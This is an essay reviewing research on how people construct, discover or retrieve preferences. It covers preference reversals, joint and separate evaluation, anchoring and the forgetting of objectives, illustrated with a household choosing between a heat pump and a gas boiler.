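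Preference reversals, in which a person ranks the options differently when only the way of asking changes, count against retrieval. They don't decide between discovery and construction, because Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig (2014) show in *Discovered Preferences for Risky and Non-Risky Goods* that people who are still discovering their preferences could produce reversals too. Testing whether the reversals survive practice is more informative. Sugden and his colleagues found that departures from the standard theory often did, while Slovic cites market experiments in which repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency removed them. The second result is ambiguous, because people can learn from penalties to be consistent without learning what they like.

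Sugden recounts a more basic objection to Plott from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Plott used psychology to explain people's errors but treated their sensible choices as needing no explanation. Kahneman compared this to studying eyesight by explaining only the illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, which also helps explain how they judge distances correctly on a clear day. By the same reasoning, whatever makes a household's answers change with the wording of a question may also influence its answers when they are steady.

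### How people construct a preference

Bettman, Luce and Payne argue in *Constructive consumer choice* (1998) that because people can process only so much information, they often lack well-defined preferences and construct them using strategies that depend on the task. In *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (2002), Carenini and Poole explain this to AI researchers by describing two of these strategies.

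In weighted adding, the person scores every option with an additive value model. Suppose a household counts 20 years of running costs and values its cupboard at 2,000 euros. A heat pump costs 12,000 euros to install and 700 a year to run, and it takes up the cupboard, so its total is 12,000 + 14,000 + 2,000 = 28,000 euros. A boiler costs 4,000 to install and 1,300 a year to run, so its total is 4,000 + 26,000 = 30,000, and the household chooses the heat pump.

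In elimination by cut-offs, the person takes the attribute that seems most important, rejects every option that fails a minimum standard on it, and repeats this with the next attribute until one option remains. The household rejects the heat pump immediately if it starts with installation cost and a limit of 10,000 euros, but rejects the boiler if it starts with running costs and a limit of 1,000 euros a year. It can therefore give either answer with the same information, depending on which attribute seems most important at that moment. An installer who mentions the price of the equipment first could easily determine the answer without meaning to.

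Cut-offs save a lot of work. A buyer has to weigh 120 values to compare 20 boilers on six attributes by weighted adding. With a price limit, the buyer checks 20 prices and might have only four boilers left to think about.

According to Carenini and Poole, people balance four goals when they pick a strategy: saving effort, deciding accurately, avoiding unpleasant emotions and being able to justify the decision. A couple whose elderly mother lives with them may hate deciding how many euros a warmer bedroom is worth, and they can avoid it by choosing on some other ground. "It was 8,000 euros cheaper" is also easier to explain to a neighbour than a weighted sum. In unfamiliar decisions, people switch strategies as they learn more about the options.

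Slovic lists further shortcuts. People ignore what the options have in common, drop differences that seem small, and bring in new attributes that favour the option they are leaning towards. They may keep doing this until one option looks at least as good as the other in every respect. A household leaning towards the heat pump might decide that the cupboard held mostly junk and remember that the old boiler always rattled. It then has no trade-off left to make, so its answer is weak evidence of how much it valued the cupboard beforehand.

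The household probably couldn't report any of this. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993) cites findings that people are typically unaware of their simplifications and use fewer pieces of information than they say they do. People who are asked whether they considered everything are therefore likely to say yes, even if they didn't.

### What people bring to the question

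Fischhoff (2005), in *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods*, divides an evaluation into four tasks: specifying the question, understanding its terms, deriving a value for that question from more basic values, and expressing that value in public. Fischhoff had held this middle position, that people construct specific preferences from basic values they already have, since the early 1990s. A household may have cared about comfort, thrift and the climate for years, and still have to work out from those concerns what a cupboard is worth. *(Re)Conceptualising ‘good’ proxy decision-making for research*, a medical paper, similarly distinguishes a patient's values, which are fairly stable, from their preferences among treatments, which they construct as they receive information.

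A survey that Gregory and colleagues describe fits this position well. It asked two groups of people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for the first group and $10,000 for the second. If people had a money value in mind, the second group's multiples should have been 100 times as large. Instead, a death caused by alcohol averaged 0.91 times the standard in the first group and 0.89 times in the second, or about $910,000 against $8,900. Across all the causes, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.94. People seem to have had firm views on which deaths were worse but no set rate for trading off deaths against dollars. Gregory and colleagues allow that there may be other explanations, and one possibility is that respondents paid little attention to the standard.

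Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, objects that people can have values even when they construct their answers. Someone may value the lives of wild animals and still struggle to say what preventing an oil spill is worth, because they don't know what a spill does to sea otters. They have to construct an answer by guessing, but the value behind it is real, and a better method could measure it more closely. This is a fair reply to the claim that unstable answers prove there is nothing to measure. It applies less well to the survey of deaths, where the two groups had the same knowledge of alcohol and differed only in the standard they saw.

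Another objection, from within marketing research, is that context does affect choices, but much of the effect arises because people find it hard to judge an attribute on its own, so they seize on whatever comparison is in front of them. Some of the best-known demonstrations also used unusual tasks that may have favoured the result. On this view, people have inherent preferences, meaning lasting tendencies to like certain things, including things that don't exist yet. These preferences are clearest when people experience a product instead of comparing descriptions of it. For example, a family that has only known hot radiators may already be disposed to love steady warmth.

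Someone who thinks preferences are constructed can accept that the family is already disposed to enjoy steady warmth, but point out that this disposition doesn't include a price. The family may be certain to enjoy the warmth and have no idea whether it is worth 500 euros a year or 50. The objection still gives people who ask comparison questions a good reason to be suspicious of comparisons on paper when they could offer a trial.

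Part of the dispute is about what "constructed" means. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven point out in *Values and preferences* (2011) that it can mean that a preference changes with the context, or that a person calculates it at the time of choice. They think all preferences are constructed in the first sense, because context affects people's goals and goals affect nearly everything. In the second sense, preferences are constructed to different degrees, depending on the person's goals, mental limits and experience.

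A preference can fit one of the two senses without fitting the other. An engineer who evaluates every heating offer with the same spreadsheet calculates a preference each time, yet gives the same answer however the installer phrases the question. Someone who wants soup in winter and salad in summer has a preference that changes with context, but this isn't a concern for survey designers. Direct comparison questions have a problem only if wording alone can change which option people pick.

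### Advice for askers

*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares measuring a preference to architecture rather than archaeology, and proposes a "building code" for doing it well. The code lists faults in how people construct preferences and suggests remedies. One fault, as Carenini and Poole explain, is that people avoid trade-offs. An asker can use swing weighting or tell people what their answers imply. For example, an adviser might say, "Your last two answers mean you would pay 6,000 euros to keep that cupboard. Is that right?"

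The rules for asking depend on the asker's purpose. A manufacturer that wants to predict sales should let people use their usual shortcuts and ask in conditions as close as possible to the real purchase, perhaps when the house is cold, the boiler is broken and the quote expires on Friday. An adviser who wants to help a household choose well should try to remove the influence of those shortcuts and conditions.

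Carenini and Poole apply this distinction to programs that learn preferences from people's behaviour. Such programs can predict similar choices in similar circumstances, but their results are a poor basis for advice unless they also identify the strategy the person was using. The household that values its cupboard at 2,000 euros should choose the heat pump whenever k is above about 16.7. If the household rejects the heat pump because of a 10,000-euro limit, a program that assumes weighted adding will infer that the household's k is below 16.7, although careful questioning might have produced 20.

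#### Guided valuation

Gregory and colleagues apply the construction account to contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something that isn't sold, such as a cleaner lake. They think the method demands too much of respondents. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents refused to name a sum or said zero, though their answers on other scales showed that they cared a great deal. People can translate their wants into money fairly easily for groceries, less easily for cars and homes, and perhaps not at all for an endangered species.

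They propose a longer procedure, which they illustrate with a pollutant spilled into Lake Michigan:

1. The analyst asks experts what the spill did, and asks three to ten groups of affected people, with three to seven members each, which of those effects matter to them. The effects become a tree of attributes, from general ones such as scenic beauty down to measurable ones such as dead fish per acre of beach.
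2. Each group scores the levels of every attribute from 0 to 100 and weights the attributes against each other. The analyst checks for consistency. If a group says that the full range of A matters twice as much as that of B, and B four times as much as C, it should agree that A matters eight times as much as C.
3. The analyst adds up the scores and converts the total into dollars at a point where the price is known. To take invented figures, if the loss of a ton of fish costs a fishery $3,000 and scores 2 points, a total of 500 points represents $750,000.
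4. The analyst varies the scores and weights to see which of them the total depends on most.

This procedure separates facts from values, so people can say how much they mind dead fish without understanding lake chemistry. It also has serious drawbacks. It replaces a random sample of hundreds or thousands with fewer than 100 people, and it needs a skilled analyst at every session. When Gregory and colleagues wrote, they knew of no one who had used it to value environmental goods in this way.

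*Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel) describes two earlier trials, called "public value forums", that combined group discussion with this kind of scoring to find out what members of the West German public wanted from energy policy. *Eliciting Environmental Values: A Constructivist Approach* (Fischhoff, 1997) reports on trials of a different guided method, applied to a proposed energy tax and a river cleanup. Citizens took part willingly and asked sensible questions about the analyses. But their answers showed only some of the sensitivity to relevant differences that a valid measure should have, so careful guidance does not guarantee a good measurement.

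#### Values before options

Ralph Keeney, the decision analyst, recommends starting even earlier. In what he calls value-focused thinking, people work out what they want before they look at any options. In Carenini and Poole's example, someone receives an attractive job offer. Most people would compare the new job with their present one. Keeney would have them first decide what they value in a job, and then consider which jobs to try for, including ones nobody has offered.

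The question "Heat pump or gas boiler?" fails this test badly. A household that wants a warm house, low bills and lower emissions might do better to insulate the loft first, but that isn't one of the two options.

Keeney also separates fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means, which only help to achieve them. This distinction can make an additive model work where it seems not to fit. If a household's weight on noise depends on where the heat pump is, Keeney would suspect that noise matters because it affects something else, in this case probably sleep. If the analyst asks about disturbed nights instead of decibels, one weight may be enough wherever the pump is.

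#### The cost of asking less

Designers of elicitation software usually want to ask fewer questions. Carenini and Poole describe a common method of interviewing some users at length, sorting them into groups with similar preferences, then asking each new user just enough questions to find the right group and adjust its model. They don't object to using this method for prediction, but they see a problem with using it for advice. Even if it produces exactly the weights that a long interview would have, users who never went through that interview haven't built those preferences in their own minds, and may neither understand nor accept a recommendation based on them.

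On the retrieval account this problem shouldn't arise, because the user would recognise the weights as their own. Carenini and Poole offer an argument but no experiment. If they are right, people who answer the long interview should accept the same advice more often than people who answer the short one, which could be tested. To reduce the harm, they suggest that a program could either estimate how much each question helps the user form a preference and keep the most helpful ones, or explain its recommendation in enough detail to make the user think through the trade-offs afterwards.

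### Does the asker steer the answer?

A questioner who helps someone build a preference may also decide what that preference is. Gregory and colleagues concede that every elicitation method, including theirs, affects the values it elicits. The last step of their procedure gives the analyst a clear opportunity to influence the result. When groups arrive at different totals, the analyst may go back and ask each one whether it could accept small changes that would bring the totals closer together. People who are unsure of their weights may well agree in order to please the analyst.

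The philosopher Douglas MacLean, as Slovic reports, raised the same worry about doctors. In shared decision-making, the doctor explains the options and the patient chooses, which is supposed to keep the doctor from imposing their wishes on the patient. But if the patient forms a preference during the explanation, the doctor has already influenced it. MacLean thought doctors should accept this role consciously and avoid dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for doing so.

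Asking only for a direct comparison also influences people's answers, through the order of the options and whatever the labels bring to mind, and it leaves no record of how. Gregory and colleagues defend their method partly on the ground that it records each step, so others can examine it. The record doesn't make a loaded question fair, but it lets a second analyst repeat the interview with the attributes in a different order. If the weights barely change, the order had little influence; otherwise, the analyst should report the range. Repeating the interview won't reveal an omission that both analysts make, such as forgetting about the cupboard.

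People can also judge which of their own conflicting answers is closer to what they really want. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman described asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, or after losing the same amount of cash. People who heard about the lost ticket first often said no, then changed their answer to yes after the question about cash. Those who heard the questions in the opposite order said yes to both. Kahneman inferred that people regard one of their answers as closer to what they really want. But when he showed people their conflicting answers to a problem about saving or losing lives, they were "dumbfounded" and could not say which was right. These observations were informal, and Sugden doubts that such judgments are any more stable than the answers themselves.

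An adviser could still use the idea by showing the household its choice twice, once with the installation cost first and once with the yearly bill first. A household that chooses the same option both times has some protection against the adviser's influence. If it can't settle on one, the adviser should say so rather than pick the version that helps the sale.

The danger is greatest when the asker has something to gain. Fischhoff and colleagues note that people look for cues in a world that may be "indifferent, helpful, or manipulative", and that they have a better chance of learning what they want if they understand what is influencing them. How long the damage lasts depends on which account is right. If people retrieve their preferences, a salesman can mislead them only about the facts. If they discover their preferences, a winter with the wrong heating system may show them their mistake.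 But if a household built its preference with the salesman's help, it has no earlier preference to return to and may sincerely defend its choice for years.

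## Experiments that change how the question is put

According to the retrieval account, a person who knows the facts should rank two options the same way no matter how the question is asked. Researchers test this by describing both options in full and changing only the form of the question. Many use gambles because a few numbers describe a gamble completely, while even a page of figures about a heat pump leaves a lot out.

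### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of bets with similar average payouts. One pair was:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The safe bet pays $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. Nobody gambled in this experiment.

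A student who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. The table shows the students' answers to six pairs of bets, as shares of the total.

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students priced the long shot higher 83% of the time after choosing the safe bet, but priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time after choosing the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

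The students weren't indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their ratings for the safe bet averaged 3.10 when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether careless mistakes could explain the table. Suppose that students truly prefer the safe bet in a proportion p of cases, and that they make mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The four percentages then imply that p(1 − p) is 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

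The calculation assumes that students make mistakes equally often whichever bet they prefer. That is doubtful for prices, because hardly anyone would ask much more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4, while students could ask far too much for the long shot, which pays up to $16. One-sided pricing errors could therefore produce much of the pattern.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation is close to this. They think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for everything else, but not far enough. The safe bet needs almost no adjustment, while the long shot needs a lot. The students' selling prices averaged $3.56 above the average payout for the long shots and 7 cents below it for the safe bets.

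In a second experiment, 66 other students named the highest price they would pay for each bet. These students did not overprice the long shots, and reversals were less common. They priced the long shot higher in about half the cases where they chose the safe bet, and priced the safe bet higher in 27% of the cases where they chose the long shot.

The second experiment gives a reason to doubt that choices in direct comparisons are sound and that only prices are at fault. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one. The same difference in losses had no such effect on their prices, while the size of the prize affected their prices but not their choices. An analyst who saw only the choices would describe the students as worried about losses, and one who saw only the prices would describe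 them as drawn to big prizes. It is not obvious that either set of answers shows their true preferences.

### Attempts to make the reversal go away

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a third experiment to rule out boredom and carelessness. Fourteen students played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8. They made each choice three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They also set each price three times. Under the pricing rule, the wheel produced an offer, and the experimenter bought the bet at that offer if it was at least as high as the student's price, so students did best by stating what the bet was worth to them. Six students still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so some of the time.

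Lichtenstein and Slovic released part of an interview with one student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Because his choices and prices contradicted each other all three times, the contradiction was probably not accidental.

The experimenter tried to talk 11 of the students out of their answers, if necessary by showing them how the answers could cost them money. At the final prices in that interview, the experimenter could sell the student the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy the safe bet back for 400. The student would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the process. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about this trick. Two refused to change either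 answer and insisted that both reflected how they felt. One student explained that his assessment of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment outside the university, in Las Vegas, and again found reversals, even for bets that lose money on average.

Economists were sceptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The attempt failed because the reversals persisted despite their changes to the method. Paying participants according to their decisions seemed to make the reversals more common, though later work has questioned the measure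 behind that comparison.

Markets have had more success in reducing preference reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) compared decisions inside and outside markets while varying payment, repetition and feedback, and Collins and James (2015) credit that work with reducing how often people reversed. In other work with repeated auctions, people's opening prices produced the usual reversals, but the sums involved had shrunk considerably by the final round. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals ran about equally in both directions, as random errors would. The auctions may only have taught people to stop overpricing long shots, so these results don't prove that people were discovering what they like.

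### Choosing and filling in the missing number

If people hold fixed trade-off rates, matching should give the same ranking as a choice. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, tested this with a problem about road safety in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. The government could adopt one of two programmes:

| | Deaths per year | Cost |
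|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

About two-thirds of the people who had to choose picked X. They were in effect willing to spend an extra $43 million to prevent 70 more deaths, or about $614,000 per death.

A different group saw the same table without the cost of X and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who wrote $40 million was valuing each extra death prevented at $400,000, so they should favour Y at the actual cost of $55 million. Nearly everyone wrote a figure below $55 million, which implies that only about 4% would have favoured X.

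In the prominence effect, people give more weight to the attribute they consider more important when they choose between two options than when they match them, which means filling in a missing number to make the options equally attractive. Believing that lives matter more than money is enough to make a choice, but it doesn't help someone work out that number.

The choosers may have ignored the money, but some of the matchers may have done little more than arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show that the choosers were the ones who got it wrong. Programme Y prevents 30 deaths for $12 million, or $400,000 each. A matcher could multiply that figure by the 100 deaths X prevents and answer $40 million without considering what a life is worth.

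If one option is better on the attribute people think matters most, a direct comparison question will make them seem to care more about that attribute than a matching question would. A household that thinks of warmth as the whole point of heating could pick the system that sounds warmer, and later say in answer to a matching question that it would accept a cooler hall for 100 euros a year. An analyst who had asked only for the choice would overestimate how much the household values warmth, at least by the standard of its later answer. Asking both questions would show the analyst how far apart the two estimates are, but not which one is right.

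### Judging options together or apart

The experiments so far changed the kind of answer people gave, from a choice to a price or a missing value. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked all participants how much they would pay, but showed some of them two options side by side and others only one of the two.

In the first study, 116 students imagined being music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Those who saw only one offered more if it was the like-new dictionary, although that difference was statistically weak on its own.

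Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mainly by its cover. When they see both together, they notice that one has twice as many entries.

Preferences also reversed when 112 students set salaries for programmers. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 but had written 10 programs in the computer language the job required. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the experienced one $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700. The students also rated how clear an idea they had of what these figures meant, on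 a scale from 1 to 4. The ratings were 3.7 for the grade average and 2.1 for the number of programs.

#### What a comparison teaches

If unfamiliar numbers cause the reversal, explaining them should remove it. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had distortion of 0.01%. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound, and half also learned that most models on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average prices each group was willing to pay.

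| What the students saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both changers, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One changer, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both changers, with range | $222 | $186 |
| One changer, with range | $222 | $177 |

The order of the prices depended on whether students saw one changer or two, but only when they didn't know the range. Students who compared the changers without knowing the range ranked them in the same order as students who knew it, so seeing the second changer seems to have given them some of the information an explanation would have.

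This is good evidence in favour of direct comparisons. A separate study by Hsee and colleagues shows that a little context can greatly change people's ratings. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant by her score on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the range of scores gave her an average of 5.1 out of 10 if she had scored 1,100 and 5.8 if she had scored 1,400. Students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best gave her averages of 3.0 and 8.3.

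People judging one thing at a time can also make plain mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that they valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware above a larger set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. They also valued an overfilled cup with 7 ounces of ice cream above an underfilled cup with 8. Both preferences reversed when people saw the options together. Preferring the smaller dinner set is hard to defend, since the owner of the larger one can throw the broken pieces away, so in this case the comparison gave the better answer.

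#### Where a comparison may mislead

A comparison can show that 0.003% is less than 0.01% without showing whether anyone can hear the difference. Knowing the range of values on the market does not show that either. Someone who pays extra for a difference on the label may get no benefit from it at home, where they listen to only one machine.

Hsee and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White in which participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour and considered two settlements. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When they saw the settlements together, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they judged each settlement alone, 71% rated the equal split higher. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people can easily tell whether a settlement is equal but don't know whether $600 is a good result until they see $500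 beside it.

It isn't clear that the comparison gives the better answer in this case. The extra $100 is real, but someone may also feel resentment every time they see the neighbour's new fence. After the dispute ends, they will live with one settlement, without the other to compare it with. An asker who wants to know which option people will choose from a list should show them the list. To find out which option people will be happier with, the asker could also ask about each one separately and look into any disagreement between the answers.

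Comparing options also helps only when the question describes them. A household told that one heat pump makes 40 decibels of noise and another makes 55 can at least see which is quieter, but a household given only the two names has no figures to compare.

### Arbitrary numbers and orderly answers

The prices people state in these studies may depend on whatever number they have just seen. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested this on 55 business students with six real products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to take both seriously.

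Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16, although the digits have nothing to do with what a keyboard is worth. For each of the six products, students with digits above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others.

Participants still ranked related products consistently, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the higher-rated wine above the lower-rated one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the first valuation is partly arbitrary and later ones are consistent with it.

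They illustrate this with a student who would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the average bottle, she must value the rare one at more than $25. Her tastes would seem sensible and consistent to anyone who saw only her later answers, but she could just as well have refused the first bottle at $25 and then given a lower, equally consistent set of prices.

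One objection is that the students had never used these products and so had to guess what they were worth. To address this, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people, mostly students, listen to an unpleasant 30-second noise before they put a price on hearing it again. Some first considered whether they would repeat the experience for 10 cents, and others considered 50 cents. Across nine rounds with noises of different lengths, the first group asked for an average of 40 cents a round and the second for 60. Both groups knew what the noise was like when they named their prices, and Ariely and colleagues report that the effect did not fade as people heard more of it.

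The anchors changed the students' prices a great deal but hardly changed how they ranked similar products, which is partly reassuring for direct comparisons. If the goal is only to learn whether someone prefers the keyboard to the trackball, asking them to compare the two may be safer than asking for a price for each.

"Would you buy this keyboard for $25?" is also a comparison, between a keyboard and $25, and answering it takes a trade-off rate. So does answering the heating algorithm's questions, which narrow down k, the number of years of running costs a household counts. Suppose the household would be comfortable with any k between 10 and 25, and the first question tests whether k is above or below 15. If the household happens to say "boiler" and answers consistently from then on, the algorithm will settle on a k between 10 and 15; if it happens to say "heat pump", the result will be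 between 15 and 25. In both cases the later answers will be consistent with the first, and the final estimate will look precise.

#### How well the anchoring results hold up

Later experiments have mostly found weaker effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, repeated part of Ariely and colleagues' work and used the result to argue for caution about striking first findings, which are more likely to be false when studies are small and many researchers are studying the same question. Uri, Joe and Leif disagreed in their blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), arguing that the new data were entirely consistent with the original and that Maniadis and colleagues had misread them as a failure to replicate.

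A larger body of evidence has made that dispute less important. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something after seeing a number. The average correlation between the number and the answer was 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the products in Ariely and colleagues' study. A correlation of 0.27 means that the anchor accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's answers. That is large enough to be a concern in a survey, but the effect is much smaller than a threefold difference in what people would pay for a keyboard.

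The kind of anchor affects how well these studies support the claim that people construct their preferences when asked. Some studies used numbers with a plausible link to the product, such as the price another person had paid, which a sensible buyer might learn from. These anchors had an average correlation of 0.42 with people's answers. The average was 0.21 in the 23 studies that used openly random numbers, and only those studies show people responding to something they knew was irrelevant. Some later experiments with random numbers found no effect.

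Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, point out that anchors reliably shift people's estimates in the classic tasks, but results for preferences have been inconsistent. The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers both and finds an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations across 2,601 results. The effect remains large after correction for unpublished studies, but it is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake.

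The two reviews disagree about the effect of paying for participants' decisions. In Li and colleagues' data, the average correlation was 0.16 in studies that paid for every participant's decisions and 0.31 in studies that paid for none. But only eight studies paid for every participant's decisions, and the difference disappeared once Li and colleagues controlled for other features of the experiments. Making the purchase real may well help, but it would be rash to rely on it to solve the problem.

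### From the laboratory to the household

Most participants in these experiments were students deciding about things that hardly mattered to them. Few people have a settled view on the price of a ticket to play a roulette bet, so such tasks make people especially likely to construct their preferences as they answer. Researchers have varied participants' experience to test whether people do the same with goods they know well.

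Choosing a heating system differs in some ways from the laboratory tasks. The stakes are far higher, and a household can think for weeks, ask friends and get several quotes. But it buys a system perhaps once in 15 years, so it gets none of the repetition that made reversals rarer in the auctions. An installer can't use the experiments with gambles to predict how often a household would change its answer, but they are a good reason to ask in more than one way before relying on that answer.

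Most of these experiments gave people the facts, which removed the first difficulty the household faces. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students knew the exact odds of every bet, and the people who considered road safety could read the deaths and costs from a table. Missing facts therefore do not explain why their answers changed with the form of the question, and the results support the claim that people construct at least some of their trade-off rates. Hsee's students come closest to lacking knowledge, because they had the distortion figure but did not know what it meant. When Hsee supplied the range, their answers stopped depending on how many options they saw, as one would expect if ignorance had been the cause.

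An installer who asks "Heat pump or gas boiler?" gives the household neither the figures nor their range. Experiments with fully described options were not designed to measure how much of the household's answer comes from lacking this information.

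## Experiments that vary knowledge and experience

Researchers can test how much a person's knowledge matters by comparing answers about familiar and unfamiliar products, or by giving only some participants information or practice. In each of the three studies in *Product Category Familiarity and Preference Construction* (Coupey, Irwin and Payne, 1998), the gap between people's choices and their answers in a matching task depended on how familiar they were with the product category.

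The results count against the retrieval account, which predicts no gap at any level of familiarity. They also count against the idea that knowledge has nothing to do with the effect of wording, because the gap would then be equally large for familiar and unfamiliar products. Coupey and colleagues' third study tested one explanation, that familiarity and the way of asking together change how much weight people put on each attribute.

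Familiarity combines several kinds of knowledge, though. Someone who has owned three bicycles knows what the figures on the label mean, remembers pushing a heavy one up a hill, and has chosen between a lighter bicycle and a cheaper one at least once. Other experimenters have tried to supply each kind of knowledge separately.

### Seeing the possible values first

Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, asked 68 students to choose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one. The pages had small pictures of either dollar bills or clouds in the corners. Among students who had read only a general description of each attribute, 46.7% chose the cheaper backpack when they saw dollar bills, compared with 11.1% when they saw clouds.

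Other students first read which values each attribute could take, for example that backpacks come in canvas, nylon, polyester or rubber, but not which values the two backpacks had. Only 7.1% of those who then saw pictures of dollar bills chose the cheaper backpack, so the pictures no longer pushed students towards it. Each group had only about 17 students, so the difference comes from a few people, but Carlson and Bond found similar protection against two other irrelevant influences.

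Carlson and Bond think that students who read the values form quick likes and dislikes, such as "I like nylon", before the pictures can affect them. However, the extra text also taught the students that exposed stitches can chafe and that thick padding stops the contents of the bag from jabbing the wearer, which may be why so few of them chose the cheaper backpack. A fourth study is better evidence for their explanation, because students drew up the lists of values themselves and the results were similar.

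An installer could copy the method by showing a household the usual range of prices, running costs and noise levels before mentioning any particular system.

### Objectives that people forget

A list of attributes helps only if it covers what the person cares about, and people often leave out things that matter to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list every objective that mattered to them in choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked any that matched something they had written. The 62 students who did the task correctly ticked an average of 13.6 objectives, but had listed only 6.0 of these themselves. 71% of the students had left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest.

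In a second study, 70 executive MBA students waited about a week before ranking their objectives, so they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of. Even so, 35% had not thought of the objective they ranked first.

In the third study, 28 students who were still looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. On average, they still failed to list 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the missed objectives 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

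The master list may have suggested objectives that the students did not really have. A student who reads "helps me develop my leadership skills" may tick it because it sounds like something a business student ought to want. Bond and colleagues added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and the students rated its importance at only 2.9. They were evidently not agreeing to everything, although a single unappealing item is a weak test. However, the study may understate how much people forget, because the students matched their own objectives to the list loosely. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as covering good networking contacts.

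A household that answers a heating question may therefore be thinking of only half its objectives. It might say "heat pump" with bills and emissions in mind, then "boiler" the next day after someone mentions the cupboard. Its trade-off rates could be the same on both days, but an analyst would see an unstable preference. The household didn't think of the cupboard on the first day, even though it had the facts about heat pumps and knew that it valued the cupboard.

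#### Prompts that help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked students who had just listed their objectives for buying a poster why they had missed so many. In about 49% of the 78 usable answers, students said they had thought too narrowly, and in 36% they said they had not thought hard enough.

To check the first explanation, they sorted the business-school objectives from their earlier study into four categories. Students thought of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, compared with an expected 1.84 and 1.36 if omissions were unrelated to category. But the researchers chose each student's best category after counting, so it would tend to exceed its expected share by luck alone. The evidence for narrow thinking is therefore weaker than it appears, because luck could account for much of the difference.

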